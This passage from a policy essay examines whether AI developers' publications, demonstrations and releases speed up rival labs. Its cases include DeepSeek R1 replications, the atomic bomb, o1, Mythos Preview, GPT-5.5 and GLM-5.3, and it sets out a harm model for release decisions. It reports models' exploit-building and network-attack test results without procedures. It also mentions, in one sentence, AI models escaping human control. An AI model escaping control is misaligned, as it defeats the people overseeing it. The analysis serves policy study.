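These effects are small beside a 23-month lag, but they cover only particular pieces of the information followers had. Cottier says methods were not a serious bottleneck partly because developers had published most of them. If OpenAI and others had kept their research secret, methods might have held followers back much more. The table therefore gives a poor estimate of what would have happened if developers had published nothing.

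The same information also helped stronger followers less. The lack of public code delayed Meta by two weeks and EleutherAI by two months, and Cottier doubts that the details of GPT-3's training made much difference to DeepMind or Google. Those companies already had the engineers, data and computing power.

### R1 after publication

When DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, it also described the model's training, including the reinforcement learning behind R1-Zero. Other groups tried the method almost at once. By 28 January, researchers at Hugging Face, an American company that hosts open models, had announced a project to recreate R1 and make all its components public, according to SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face wants to reverse-engineer DeepSeek’s R1 reasoning model* (2025). Hugging Face's *Open-R1* lists several small replications that appeared within two weeks of R1's release. One of them,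 TinyZero, used a base model with 3 billion parameters and less than $30 of computing to reproduce the moment when a model starts to reconsider its own work. Researchers at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology obtained similar behaviour from a 7-billion-parameter maths model.

These projects reproduced the mechanism but not R1's performance. *How Difficulty-Aware Staged Reinforcement Learning Enhances LLMs' Reasoning Capabilities* (2025) reviews the open replications of R1-Zero and reports that the best 7-billion-parameter model among them scored 43.3% on AIME 2024. R1-Zero, which was nearly a hundred times larger, scored 77.9%.

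A better test of the published recipe is to apply it to a model that DeepSeek also used. In *DAPO* (2025), researchers from ByteDance and several universities started from Qwen2.5-32B, the base model that DeepSeek had raised to 47% on AIME by reinforcement learning alone. Their first attempt reached 30%. They then added improvements one at a time:

| Training method | AIME 2024 score |
|---|---|
| Basic published method | 30% |
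| + ignoring attempts cut off for length | 36% |
| + allowing unlikely words to gain probability faster | 38% |
| + a gradual penalty for very long answers | 41% |
| + giving every word equal weight, so that long answers count for more | 42% |
| + replacing questions that the model always or never solves | 50% |

The second improvement shows how a single setting can matter. DeepSeek's method compares each word's new probability with its old one:

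r = new probability / old probability

If a successful attempt has advantage A, training tries to increase the smaller of r · A and (1 + ε) · A, where r is a word's new probability divided by its old one. Once r reaches 1 + ε, making the word more likely in that update brings no further gain. With the usual ε of 0.2, a word with a probability of 1% can rise to about 1.2%, while one with 90% can rise to 100%. Likely words therefore become dominant, and the model's attempts at a question grow nearly identical, which leaves little to learn from comparing them. The ByteDance group raised ε in the upper limit to 0.28, which left more room for unusual attempts.

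DeepSeek knew that this setting was important. A longer version of *DeepSeek-R1*, from January 2026, reports an ε of 10 for the first round of R1's reinforcement learning and explains that too low a value makes the model worse, while too high a value can make training unstable. But in May 2025, Zhang, Deng and colleagues wrote in *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* that DeepSeek had not released its training data or detailed settings. The ByteDance group therefore had to work out for itself something that DeepSeek could easily have disclosed.

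The group suspected that the original report had left out critical details, which would explain the gap between 30% and 47%. The problems DeepSeek trained on, which it did not publish, may also have been better than the group's 17,000. The group still overtook DeepSeek's result in half as many training steps by March 2025, about two months after R1 came out, so incomplete publication delayed this group by two months at most.

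Many projects described as replications of R1 used its outputs rather than its method. Zhang and colleagues list one team that trained the same Qwen base model on 1.4 million examples, many of them with reasoning written by R1. Its model scored 72.7% on AIME, far above the ByteDance group's 50%. As in DeepSeek's own comparison, a model of this size gained more from R1's outputs than from reinforcement learning. A replica's score is therefore weak evidence of the value of publication unless its developers also report where they got their training examples.

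### Influence in both directions

A company can trail the leader in capability and still publish more about its methods. DeepSeek released R1 after OpenAI had shown its first reasoning model, o1, but DeepSeek described its training far more fully. Within two weeks of R1's release, Hugging Face had added DeepSeek's reinforcement learning method to its widely available training software, so other developers could apply it to their own models.

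The Chinese company DeepSeek based its method on American research, simplifying an earlier method called PPO that researchers at OpenAI published in 2017. After an American company took up DeepSeek's method, the ByteDance group published an improved version, along with its code and data.

This is clear evidence that Western developers of open tools adopted a Chinese method. It is harder to tell whether the leading American companies did too, because they disclose little about how they train their reasoning models. If they did, a Chinese developer's publication may have sped up the release of American models that the developer would later have to match.

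R1 may have influenced those companies even if they learned nothing from it. According to Hugging Face, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded to R1 by announcing that the company would bring some releases forward. OpenAI was reacting to competition rather than using a published method, but its response suggests that a follower can affect when the leader releases its models.

### Staff, leaks and guesswork

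Followers can also learn unpublished methods by hiring people who know them. An engineer who changes employers knows which experiments failed and how to rescue a training run that goes wrong. Cottier estimated that a GPT-3-like project needed a team with two years' combined experience, and a new employee may supply much of that at once, even without disclosing any secrets.

The contribution of such a move is hard to measure. The safety researcher Geoffrey Irving left OpenAI for DeepMind in October 2019. He has recalled that colleagues at DeepMind began scaling up language models soon after he arrived, and that GPT-3 later gave the work an organisational push. The timing is consistent with Irving having brought the method from OpenAI, but DeepMind may have been about to start anyway.

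Leaks can undo a decision to hold a model back. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion through a hosted service before releasing the weights. Somebody leaked the weights 12 days later, as *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) recounts. A follower with leaked weights does not necessarily learn how to train the next model. For that it would need leaked code, data or research notes. Cottier left leaks and espionage out of his study because they seemed to have played no part in the spread of GPT-3-like models.

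A product can also reveal something about how it works. Suppose a model spends ten seconds on an easy sum and two minutes on a hard one, and the company bills customers for text it never displays. A competitor might guess that the model writes out hidden reasoning and that longer reasoning improves the answer. The competitor would still have to discover how to train a model to reason well. Such clues are most useful to engineers who are deciding which of several plausible methods to try first.

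### How much leading developers still publish

Cottier predicted in 2022, with 70% confidence, that Google, DeepMind and OpenAI would publish less about their language models than they had in the previous three years. He expected them to protect their commercial advantage, avoid the attention of regulators and reduce the risk of misuse.

Research on reasoning models in 2025 fits his prediction. In March, the ByteDance group complained that developers were concealing the most important parts of their training recipes, and cited the reports on both o1 and R1. DeepSeek was more open than OpenAI, but outsiders still lacked its data and settings. It had published many of the settings by January 2026, but by then other groups had spent a year finding their own. A company can therefore gain a reputation for openness while withholding the information that would save a rival the most work, at least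 until that information is less useful.

Publishing a method and releasing a model are separate decisions. In February 2019 OpenAI published most of the method behind the full GPT-2 but kept the model in-house. A company that delays a release for safety reasons but presents the method at a conference can likewise still help rivals catch up.

### Would followers have found the methods anyway?

One objection is that secrecy achieves little, because several people tend to have the same good idea at about the same time. Some evidence supports this. Hugging Face notes that OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, acknowledged after R1's release that DeepSeek had found ideas similar to those behind o1. OpenAI had not published its method, although DeepSeek knew that o1 existed.

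Cottier considered the same question for GPT-3. He estimated that if OpenAI had not published the relevant papers, another developer would have taken about six months to produce a model with GPT-3's capabilities or to discover the scaling laws behind it, which predict how performance improves with size. His 90% confidence interval is one to 18 months. The estimate is only a judgement, but it suggests that independent discovery was likely and would still have taken time.

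Whether a follower benefits from those six months depends on what else it lacks. Suppose it would need m months to find a method by itself and c months to obtain enough chips to train the model. If it can do both at once, publication saves it

max(m, c) − c months

With m = 6 and c = 2, the follower saves four months. With c = 9 it saves nothing, because it would have found the method before the chips arrived. The formula ignores the fact that researchers also need chips for the experiments that lead to a new method. A shortage of chips may therefore lengthen m as well as c, and make a published method more valuable than the formula implies.

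Cottier also estimates that OpenAI held back the GPT-3 paper for four months and DeepMind held back the Gopher paper for nine, partly to postpone wide access to powerful models. He thinks both delays probably slowed the spread of such models significantly, though he did not estimate by how much.

The reply is more convincing for large laboratories than for small groups, because a large laboratory can test many ideas itself and does not need others' settings. The rivals that a leading company has in mind when it defends a release are usually large laboratories. However, Cottier thinks that before GPT-3, Google and DeepMind had the engineers, data and computing power to build such a model but did not know how useful it would be.

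## Does knowing that something can be done speed up rivals?

If Cottier is right, Google and DeepMind mainly lacked a reason to think a model like GPT-3 was worthwhile before it appeared. A leader's success can supply that reason even if the leader publishes nothing and lets no outsider use the model. Knowing about the success probably speeds up rivals that already have the staff and chips. The size of the effect is very uncertain, because the news usually reaches rivals along with other information, and some of them may have been close to succeeding already.

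### How a success changes a rival's decision

Suppose a laboratory is considering a project that would cost 3 and be worth 10 if it succeeded, in hundreds of millions of dollars, say. The laboratory puts the chance of success at 20%, so the expected gain is

0.2 × 10 − 3 = −1

and it declines. Then a rival succeeds at the same thing. The laboratory raises its estimate to 90%, which makes the expected gain

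0.9 × 10 − 3 = 6

The managers who turned the project down now find the money and move engineers onto it.

The laboratory breaks even at a 30% chance of success, so news of the rival's success changes its decision only if it raises the laboratory's estimate above 30%. A laboratory that already put the chance at 40% would have gone ahead anyway. If the first laboratory's own experiments would have raised its estimate above 30% within six months, the news made it start at most six months sooner.

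The laboratory's estimate is the chance that the capability is achievable, multiplied by the chance that its own staff are good enough to achieve it. The original 20% might come from chances of 22% and 90%. The rival's success raises the first chance to 100% but leaves the second unchanged, so the estimate rises to 90%. A weaker laboratory, whose staff have only a 25% chance, would go from about 5% to 25% and still decide not to try. Knowing that something is possible should therefore help strong rivals most, whereas published details seem to have helped weak ones more, since the lack of public code delayed EleutherAI longer than Meta.

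A rival's success can also shrink the prize. If coming second were worth only 3, the laboratory would lose money on average even with a 90% chance of success. But if the leader's product sells well, the laboratory may conclude that the prize is larger than it thought.

Knowing that something works can also save a follower from searching in the wrong places. Suppose only one of four approaches works, and a laboratory needs six months to try each. If it tries them one at a time in random order, it will need 15 months on average. If the leader's product reveals enough to rule out two of the wrong approaches, the average falls to nine months. If the product reveals nothing about the method, the laboratory still has to search, but it knows not to give up after the third failure.

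### Ideas, attention and secrecy

*Information Hazards*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011), classifies the ways true information can cause harm. A data hazard comes from specifics, such as the genetic sequence of a deadly pathogen. An idea hazard comes from a general idea alone, because a well-prepared developer can work out the details. Bostrom adds that the "mere demonstration" that something is possible, such as a nuclear bomb, sometimes makes others more likely to replicate it.

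An attention hazard arises when drawing attention to an idea that is already public makes harm more likely. Someone looking for an effective way to do harm has countless options to search through, so pointing out a few of the most potent can help them a great deal. Researchers had discussed automated hacking for years before any AI model was good at it. A company that announces such a model adds little to the idea, but it tells every rival that automated hacking is now a promising area to invest in.

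Bostrom warns that trying to conceal an idea can also backfire, because an adversary who notices the attempt may infer that the idea is valuable. A company that restricts a model because of its hacking skills, and explains why, warns defenders but also draws attention to those skills.

Bostrom also considers a country that is already far ahead in military technology but may be unable to keep secrets more than about one generation beyond its enemy's level. If it then develops new weapons faster, its lead stays the same and both countries reach more destructive weapons sooner. Such a country might do better to advance as slowly as it can while keeping an acceptable lead. The argument would apply to a leading AI company if its successes speed up its rivals enough. But Bostrom catalogues these hazards without trying to determine how common or serious they are, so estimating the size of the effect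 requires evidence from actual cases.

### The atomic bomb

Chemists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and within a few years scientists in Britain, the United States, Germany, Japan and the Soviet Union were studying whether it could power a bomb. In April 1942 a young Soviet physicist, Georgy Flyorov, wrote to Stalin that Western scientists had stopped publishing on fission. He concluded they were working on it in secret, the inference Bostrom warns about. Soviet spies were already sending British research home. Stalin approved a programme that year but kept it small.

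The United States bombed Hiroshima on 6 August 1945. Two weeks later Stalin set up a committee with sweeping powers to build a Soviet bomb, under his security chief, Lavrentiy Beria. Spies had been supplying secrets for almost four years without prompting an effort on this scale, which suggests that the demonstration moved Stalin in a way that technical reports had not. But the end of the war with Germany in May had also freed people and factories for other work. And besides making the bomb seem more feasible, Hiroshima made it seem more valuable, because Stalin now faced a rival that had one.

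On 12 August the American government published the Smyth Report, an official account of its bomb project. The report described the main methods the Americans had used to produce uranium and plutonium for bombs, but not how to design the weapon. Soviet scientists could use it to decide which methods to try first. The report was an imperfect guide to which methods to abandon, because the Americans had dropped the gas centrifuge during the war and it later became the standard machine for enriching uranium.

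Spies supplied much of what the report left out. The physicist Klaus Fuchs, who worked at the American bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, passed on details of the plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, was nearly a copy of it. The historian David Holloway, in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), cites estimates that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without this intelligence. Soviet scientists tested a lighter and more powerful design of their own in 1951, which makes those dates plausible.

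By that estimate, the spies saved the Soviets two or three years. It doesn't measure how much time the demonstration at Hiroshima saved, because it takes the bombing as given. The effects are hard to separate because each source of information made the others more useful. Beria suspected that some of the intelligence was disinformation, but the explosion proved that an American bomb worked, and Soviet scientists could check the spies' reports against the Smyth Report.

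One example that didn't involve spies is a group of German physicists whom the British were holding in a country house called Farm Hall when they heard the news of Hiroshima. Werner Heisenberg, a leader of the German nuclear programme, at first refused to believe it. Eight days later he gave his colleagues a lecture that explained, largely correctly, how such a bomb could work. Press reports had given him some details, and explaining a bomb is much easier than building one. But knowing that the Americans had succeeded seems to have made him redo calculations he'd had years to correct.

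### The first followers of o1-preview

OpenAI hid o1-preview's reasoning and did not publish the training method. However, when it announced the model in September 2024, it said it had used large-scale reinforcement learning and published charts showing that the model's scores rose with more training and more time to think. Rivals therefore learned the general idea as well as the fact that it worked. DeepSeek released a preview of its own reasoning model ten weeks later, and Alibaba followed within about a week.

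The speed suggests that a rough idea and the knowledge that it could be done were enough for companies with good engineers, though they still had to find a method. Many outside researchers guessed that o1 searched through branching solutions or learned from a score for each step. DeepSeek tried both and gave them up, so a follower that knows only the result can also waste effort on a wrong guess about the leader's method.

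o1-preview may have saved DeepSeek less time than the dates suggest. In February 2024, seven months before OpenAI released it, DeepSeek had published a paper on training models to do maths by reinforcement learning, using the method it later applied to R1, so it was already heading in this direction. R1 also started from the V3 base model, which DeepSeek released only in December 2024. Even if the company had learned of o1 much earlier, it would have had to finish V3 before training R1 in that form.

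But rivals had hints before September 2024. Reuters reported in November 2023 that some people at OpenAI thought a project called Q* might be a breakthrough, partly because of its success at school-level maths. In July 2024 Reuters described a reasoning project called Strawberry. If these reports influenced DeepSeek, the lag should run from the first credible rumour, which makes it about a year rather than ten weeks. o1-preview probably led several companies to give reasoning higher priority and saved them some months, but there is too little public evidence to say how many.

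### Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5

Claude Mythos Preview is a clearer test, because Anthropic announced what the model could do in April 2026 but kept it from most outsiders. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first model that could build sophisticated exploits (working attacks on software flaws) from start to finish by itself. Anthropic gave access to trusted defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. Other developers could learn that the capability existed, but they had little opportunity to train on the model's outputs.

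OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reached a similar level within weeks. AISI tests models on "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, GPT-5.5 completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts, matching Mythos Preview's first result. A newer version of Mythos Preview then completed it in 6 of 10. With so few attempts, the difference could be due to chance, but the newer version also completed a second simulated attack that no model had finished before.

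On shorter tasks the two models were almost level. AISI had six that it estimated would each take a human expert at least eight hours. Mythos Preview solved all six every time under a limit on how much text it could use. GPT-5.5 always solved five, and solved the sixth once the testers removed the limit.

A few weeks is probably too short for OpenAI to have copied Mythos Preview, even if it had obtained the model's outputs. It is also too short for Anthropic's announcement to have helped by showing that such a model was possible, because a project approved that day would not have produced a finished model by the end of April. Amodei has said that Anthropic held Mythos back from February, so rumours might have reached OpenAI earlier, but two months is enough time for some extra post-training at most.

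The better explanation is that both companies were approaching the same capability with similar methods and resources. In February 2026, before it reported on either model, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks that leading models could complete with 80% reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Results from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, implied a doubling time of 4.2 months for software tasks in general. If hacking improves along with programming, a company can end up with a model that is good at hacking without deciding to build one, so there may be no decision for a rival's demonstration to influence.

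Both models then performed well above AISI's trend, and AISI describes their April results as some of the largest jumps it has seen. The fact that two companies made such jumps in the same month also suggests a common cause, though AISI could not tell whether the jumps marked a new trend.

The case therefore supports the "someone else will release it" defence. The release of GPT-5.5 was almost independent of Mythos Preview, and Anthropic could not have prevented it by saying nothing in April. But OpenAI was roughly level with Anthropic, so the case is weak evidence about a follower several months behind.

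### GLM-5.3

Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 in mid-August, four months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. That was long enough for the announcement to have influenced the work.

*Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, a test using flaws in the Chrome browser's V8 engine, and Mythos Preview did so in 56. The difference is small enough to be due to chance. Anthropic ran these tests and benefits when officials worry about Chinese open models, but the American government's testers at CAISI reached broadly similar conclusions. They put GLM-5.3 about four months behind the American frontier on hacking.

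Z.ai had improved quickly. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) judged the company's previous model, released in June, to be about as good at hacking as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. On a harder Anthropic test, neither model took full control of a program in any of 100 tasks, but GLM-5.3 did so in 4%. A follower that depends on the leader should make a jump like the leader's after its usual lag, and Z.ai's improvement looks like such a jump.

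Another measure casts doubt on that. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* finds that GLM-5.3 matches the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. Six to seven months before August was before Mythos Preview, so on this measure Z.ai had not yet matched the jump.

Z.ai's account of its training fits proof of possibility quite well. Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Abdullahi, in *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, reports that Z.ai kept GLM-5.2's base model and credits all the gains to more reinforcement learning and artificial training environments. Hacking suits this kind of training because a program can check whether an exploit works. Z.ai could have read about Mythos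 Preview in April, decided that hacking was worth the effort and had results by August. But it could equally have decided in January, since GLM-5.2 was already doing well on security tests in June, only two months after the announcement.

Copying may also have contributed, though probably not from Mythos Preview itself. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested GLM-5.2 was a distillation of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and that Z.ai did not respond to a request for comment. Anthropic's September account adds an older Claude model and another American company's leading model as possible teachers. GLM-5.3 could have inherited something from any of these through GLM-5.2, or Z.ai could have used one of them to write its training environments. But at the launch, Lambert wrote in Interconnects'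 *GLM-5.3* that "it's really not a distillation story".

In developing GLM-5.3, Z.ai may therefore have benefited from knowing that the capability was possible, distilled models other than Mythos Preview, or worked independently. GLM-5.3 does show that restricting access to one model did not keep a similar capability out of an open-weight model for more than about five months. Fasano and colleagues say Anthropic had expected the ability to spread because AI was improving so rapidly. That forecast would hold even if rivals had learned nothing from the announcement.

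### Simultaneous discovery

In 1922 the sociologist William Ogburn and his colleague Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently, including calculus (Newton and Leibniz) and natural selection (Darwin and Wallace). They argued that once a culture has the necessary knowledge and tools, someone is likely to make the discovery, whoever the individuals are. If AI works the same way, a follower that succeeds soon after a leader may be drawing on the same chips, papers and methods. In that case, it would have succeeded on the same date even if the leader had failed.

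The sociologist Robert Merton went further in the early 1960s, arguing that scientific discoveries are normally made more than once, independently. He thought many looked unique only because other researchers stopped once they learned they had been beaten. On this view, a demonstration can slow rivals down. AI developers have more reason to continue than scientists do, because the second company to sell a good model can still make a lot of money, while scientists get little credit for coming second.

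The main weakness of this evidence is that some of the discoveries listed as simultaneous were years apart. A capability may be inevitable within a decade and still arrive a year earlier because a leader showed that it was possible. Such lists also leave out discoveries that nobody repeated, so they cannot show how often a second discoverer was close behind.

The atomic bomb shows how both explanations can be true at different stages. The discovery of fission led several countries to investigate building a weapon within a few years, largely on their own. Only the United States built one during the war, and the Soviet Union started its largest effort after seeing the result.

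### Evidence that would tell them apart

Dated internal records would be the most useful evidence. If Z.ai's plans, budgets or computer files showed that it began building its hacking environments in January 2026, Mythos Preview could not have prompted the decision. If the company had rejected the project in March and then approved it in late April, citing Anthropic's announcement, there would be a strong case that proof of possibility prompted the decision. Stalin's decree is persuasive because it is a dated record of this kind, although the end of the war complicates the inference. Where companies keep their records private, job advertisements and chip purchases could be rough substitutes.

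Without such records, researchers could compare successes that leaders announced with those they kept secret. DeepMind, for example, had Gopher for a year before publishing the results. If rivals tend to match secret models as quickly as announced ones, announcements do little to speed them up. This comparison would require many cases, and some secrets leak. Leaders may also choose to hide the models that are hardest to match, which would make secrecy look more effective than it is.

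Researchers can also compare skills. Suppose rivals' scores on hacking and chemistry tests are both rising by two points a month. After a leader demonstrates hacking, their hacking scores rise by five points a month and their chemistry scores by three. Whatever sped up chemistry probably also sped up hacking by about one point a month, leaving about two that are specific to hacking. The demonstration might explain those two points, but so might a new training technique that suits hacking. It would help to know whether the rivals' scores began rising faster before or after the demonstration.

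Researchers can also check whether rivals copied choices that the shared conditions did not dictate. If several companies were training reasoning models in different ways and all switched to the leader's method soon after seeing its product, better chips would not explain the switch. Independent progress would be more likely if each company reached the same score with its own method.

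## How does the calculation change when rivals' releases depend on the leader's?

A leader usually has to decide before anyone has gathered such evidence, but it can still work out how much the answer matters. If its release causes an unsafeguarded rival model to come out even a few weeks sooner, the harm the rival model does in those weeks can exceed the harm the leader's own model does during the whole lag.

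### The harm that a release adds

A simple model of the decision needs five quantities.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| h | Harm per month while a model without effective safeguards is available | 10 |
| s | Fraction of that harm that remains when people can use only the leader's safeguarded model | 0.1 |
| L1 | Months until an unsafeguarded follower arrives if the leader releases now | 4 |
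| L0 | Months until it arrives if the leader releases nothing | 12 |
| T | Number of months the leader looks ahead, which is longer than L0 | 24 |

The harm can be in any unit, such as millions of dollars of damage from cyberattacks. The calculation assumes premise 2 of the defence, that once the follower's model is out, anyone who wants to do harm can use it. The harm is then h a month whether or not the leader has released its own model.

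If the leader releases, people have a safeguarded model for L1 months and an unsafeguarded one for the rest of the period:

harm with release = s·h·L1 + h·(T − L1)

If the leader holds back, there is no harm until the follower arrives in month L0:

harm without release = h·(T − L0)

Subtracting one from the other gives

harm added by release = s·h·L1 + h·(L0 − L1)

The term s·h·L1 is the direct harm from the leader's own model during the lag. The term h·(L0 − L1) is the harm from acceleration, because the release makes an unsafeguarded model available that much sooner. T drops out because the two cases are identical after the date when the follower would have arrived anyway. Assuming that the follower's release is independent means setting L0 equal to L1, which makes the acceleration term zero.

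With the example numbers, the totals are as follows.

| | Leader releases | Leader holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Harm before the follower arrives | 0.1 × 10 × 4 = 4 | 0 |
| Harm after the follower arrives | 10 × 20 = 200 | 10 × 12 = 120 |
| Total | 204 | 120 |

The release adds 84. A company that assumed independence would expect the follower in month 4 with or without the release, compare 204 with 200, and conclude that the release added only 4. Four months for L1 is in line with measured lags, but nobody has measured L0, and 12 months is only an illustration.

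Acceleration does more harm than the leader's own model once L0 − L1 exceeds s·L1, which is 0.4 months here, or about 12 days. Better safeguards lower this threshold because they reduce the direct harm but not the harm from acceleration. For a leader with excellent safeguards, nearly all the harm from a release may therefore come from accelerating its followers.

Dependence can matter to the calculation even if the leader is unsure of it. Suppose there is a 25% chance that the lags are 4 and 12 months, and a 75% chance that the follower will arrive in month 4 whatever the leader does. The expected addition is 0.25 × 84 + 0.75 × 4 = 24, still six times the figure under independence. Even a 5% chance of dependence would make the expected harm from acceleration equal to the direct harm.

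Without the leader's release, a dependent follower's model may be weaker as well as later. If it would do 8 units of harm a month instead of 10, the total harm without the release falls to 96 units, and the release adds 108.

The formula also covers the followers Karnofsky worries about, who would speed up if the leader paused. L0 is then smaller than L1, and the harm from acceleration becomes negative. In the example, releasing would reduce total harm if holding back led the follower to release before month 3.6 instead of in month 4.

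The formula assumes that every month of delay avoids a month of harm, which favours restraint. This is right if defences improve with time, for instance if a programme to replace vulnerable software will finish on a fixed date. But people may defend themselves only after attacks begin, so that the harm lasts 12 months from whenever an unsafeguarded model appears. In that case, the follower's model does 120 units of harm whether or not the leader releases, and the leader's release adds only the 4 units it causes directly. Releasing would also bring the 120 units forward by eight months, which is still harmful, but less so than adding 80 units.

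### How dependent the follower has to be

A lag that triples when the leader holds back implies very heavy dependence. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), an economist's analysis of agreements to pause AI development, offers a way to relate the two lags to the degree of dependence. Gan divides a follower's progress into what comes from its own research and what comes from diffusion, which is knowledge that reaches it from the leader. Diffusion closes a fixed share of the gap each month, so it slows as the follower catches up with a leader that has stopped.

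Suppose the follower has been keeping pace with the leader, its own research runs at a constant speed, and a share d of its progress comes from diffusion. Let L1 be the time it needs to reach the leader's present level if the leader keeps going, and L0 the time it needs if the leader stops. Gan's equation can then take the form

L0 / L1 = −ln(1 − d) / d

When d is close to zero the ratio is close to one, which is the independent case. With L1 = 4, h = 10 and s = 0.1, other shares give these results:

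| Share of the follower's progress that comes from the leader | L0 in months | Harm added by release |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4.0 | 4 |
| 10% | 4.2 | 6 |
| 25% | 4.6 | 10 |
| 50% | 5.5 | 19 |
| 80% | 8.0 | 44 |
| 94% | 12.0 | 84 |

The example with L0 = 12 requires a follower that gets 94% of its progress from the leader, far more than the evidence on distillation and published methods supports. But the harm from acceleration exceeds the direct harm once the follower gets more than about 18% of its progress from the leader. A leader that thinks its followers do most of their own work can therefore still underestimate the harm by a factor of two or more.

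These figures probably overstate the effect of withholding a single model. In Gan's analysis the leader stops advancing, whereas a company that keeps one model in-house may still publish papers, lose staff to rivals and sell access to its older models. Gan's main example, in which a six-month lead becomes a 12-month wait and diffusion supplies 81% of the follower's initial progress, is based on another group's scenario. Gan notes that the 81% is a modelled estimate that nobody has measured directly.

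### Benefits and the defenders' head start

The independence assumption also understates the benefits of release. Suppose a model of this kind does b units of good a month, and the follower's is as useful as the leader's. If the leader doesn't release, people wait until month L0 for these benefits, so releasing adds b·L0, which is 12b in the example. A company that assumed independence would count only 4b.

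The release is worthwhile if the added benefits exceed the added harm:

b·L0 > s·h·L1 + h·(L0 − L1)

With the example numbers, b must exceed 7 under dependence but only 1 under independence. With a 25% chance of dependence, the expected benefit is 6b and the expected harm is 24, so b must exceed 4. Dependence raises the threshold for b, but never above h, because if a capability does more good than harm even without safeguards, people gain by having it sooner.

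A release can also help defenders. If the people who maintain important software can use the leader's model to find and fix flaws before a model without safeguards arrives, the later harm will be smaller. Suppose their four-month head start reduces that harm by 20%, from 10 units a month to 8. The total with release then falls from 204 to 164. A company that assumed rivals' releases didn't depend on its own would compare this with 200 and conclude that releasing prevents 36 units of harm. But the total without release is actually 120, so releasing still adds 44. Defenders would have to reduce the later harm by 42% to make up for the rival model's earlier arrival.

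A head start is also worth little if the defenders are slow to use it. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) considers giving selected defenders a model before releasing it to everyone. The defenders gain an exclusive head start only if their protections are in place before the public release and before attackers obtain a substitute. Suppose defenders need six months on average, the public release comes six months after they get the model, and attackers need about 12.6 months on average to find a substitute, as in Commey's baseline. If the defenders' and attackers' times follow the exponential distribution Commey uses, the defenders have a 52% chance of finishing in time. That chance falls to 37% if the leader's outputs or announcements help attackers get a substitute in four months on average.

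The head start is therefore a reason to give defenders early access, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, but not necessarily to release the model to everyone.

### When the corrected sum favours release

Acceleration is a reason to hold back a release only if holding back would delay the follower by a useful amount. When two developers are about equally advanced and work in similar ways, as Anthropic and OpenAI apparently were with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, holding back would barely delay the follower, so L0 and L1 are nearly equal. Almost all the harm from releasing is then direct harm, which modest benefits can outweigh.

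Release is also more attractive when the people it would help have no other way to get the capability. Commey argues that withholding a model delays only those who lack other routes to a comparable one. A state agency may be able to steal the weights, distil the model or use a foreign one, while a volunteer who maintains a small piece of software can do none of these. In Commey's baseline, well-resourced attackers have a 61% chance of obtaining a substitute within a year, compared with 50% for dispersed defenders, so an open release at the start helps the defenders more. Those rates are illustrative, and Commey warns that the result does not by itself justify release. Release also gives access to petty criminals who would never have found a substitute.

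A leader can also release in ways that make copying harder. *What Can Firms Do in the Face of Model Distillation?* (2026) analyses a market in which a smaller firm can distil a larger firm's model and undercut it. If the authorities can detect distillation reliably, a large enough penalty deters it completely, whatever the larger firm charges. When the larger firm's price is high, the smaller firm has reason to distil less and compete on price instead of quality. If such measures delayed the follower's model from month 4 to month 9, the leader's release would add 39 units of harm instead of 84, because each month of delay avoids 10 units from the follower's model and allows only one more from the leader's.

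### Being first, matching a rival and making a rule

The formula applies to a company that would be the first to release a capability. A company that trails overall can still be first if its model can do something dangerous that no available model can. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* partly accounts for this by recommending the most intensive checks for open models that exceed the best closed ones. But its test compares a new model with the models that exist on the day of release, so it would miss any effect on later models.

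The defence is much stronger when a comparable rival model is already out, because L0 and L1 are then both zero and a new release adds no harm. If the rival distilled its model from the leader's previous one, that affects whether the earlier release was wise, but not how much harm a new one would add.

Even then, the added harm is zero only if premise 2 holds. That requires attackers to know about the rival's model, be able to switch to it easily and gain nothing from using both models together. Williams and colleagues consider the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely to hold, because models with different strengths can do more in combination. They add that an attacker might choose a famous model over a more dangerous but lesser-known one.

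The argument is even weaker for accidents. If a model sometimes gives bad medical advice, a second such model will harm more people by reaching more users. If each of two models has an independent 1% chance of escaping human control, the chance that at least one escapes is nearly 2%, so the second model adds almost as much risk as the first.

How the rival has released its model also matters, because a developer can withdraw a closed model but not an open-weight one, a difference that *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) stresses. Suppose a rival offers an unsafeguarded model through an API, and public pressure forces it to shut the service after three months. If the leader has meanwhile published the weights of an equally dangerous model, people can go on misusing it for the remaining 21 months, causing 210 units of harm. The defence is stronger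 when the rival's model is open-weight, because that model will remain available.

A company that releases a model to match a rival's can't change the rival's existing model, but it may affect later models, including the rival's next one. If the company's new model is better than the rival's at anything followers want to copy, they may train on it, as MiniMax reportedly did when it switched to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release.

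A company's standing rule for responding to rivals' models also covers models that nobody has built yet, so the company cannot treat all of those models as fixed. By October 2025, thirteen organisations had published safety frameworks, and Williams and colleagues found that at least six took competitors' models into account. Anthropic's policy at the time allowed it to lower its safeguards if a less careful rival had passed one of its danger thresholds or was "on track to imminently pass" it. OpenAI's policy required rigorous confirmation that another developer had built or released such a model without comparable safeguards.

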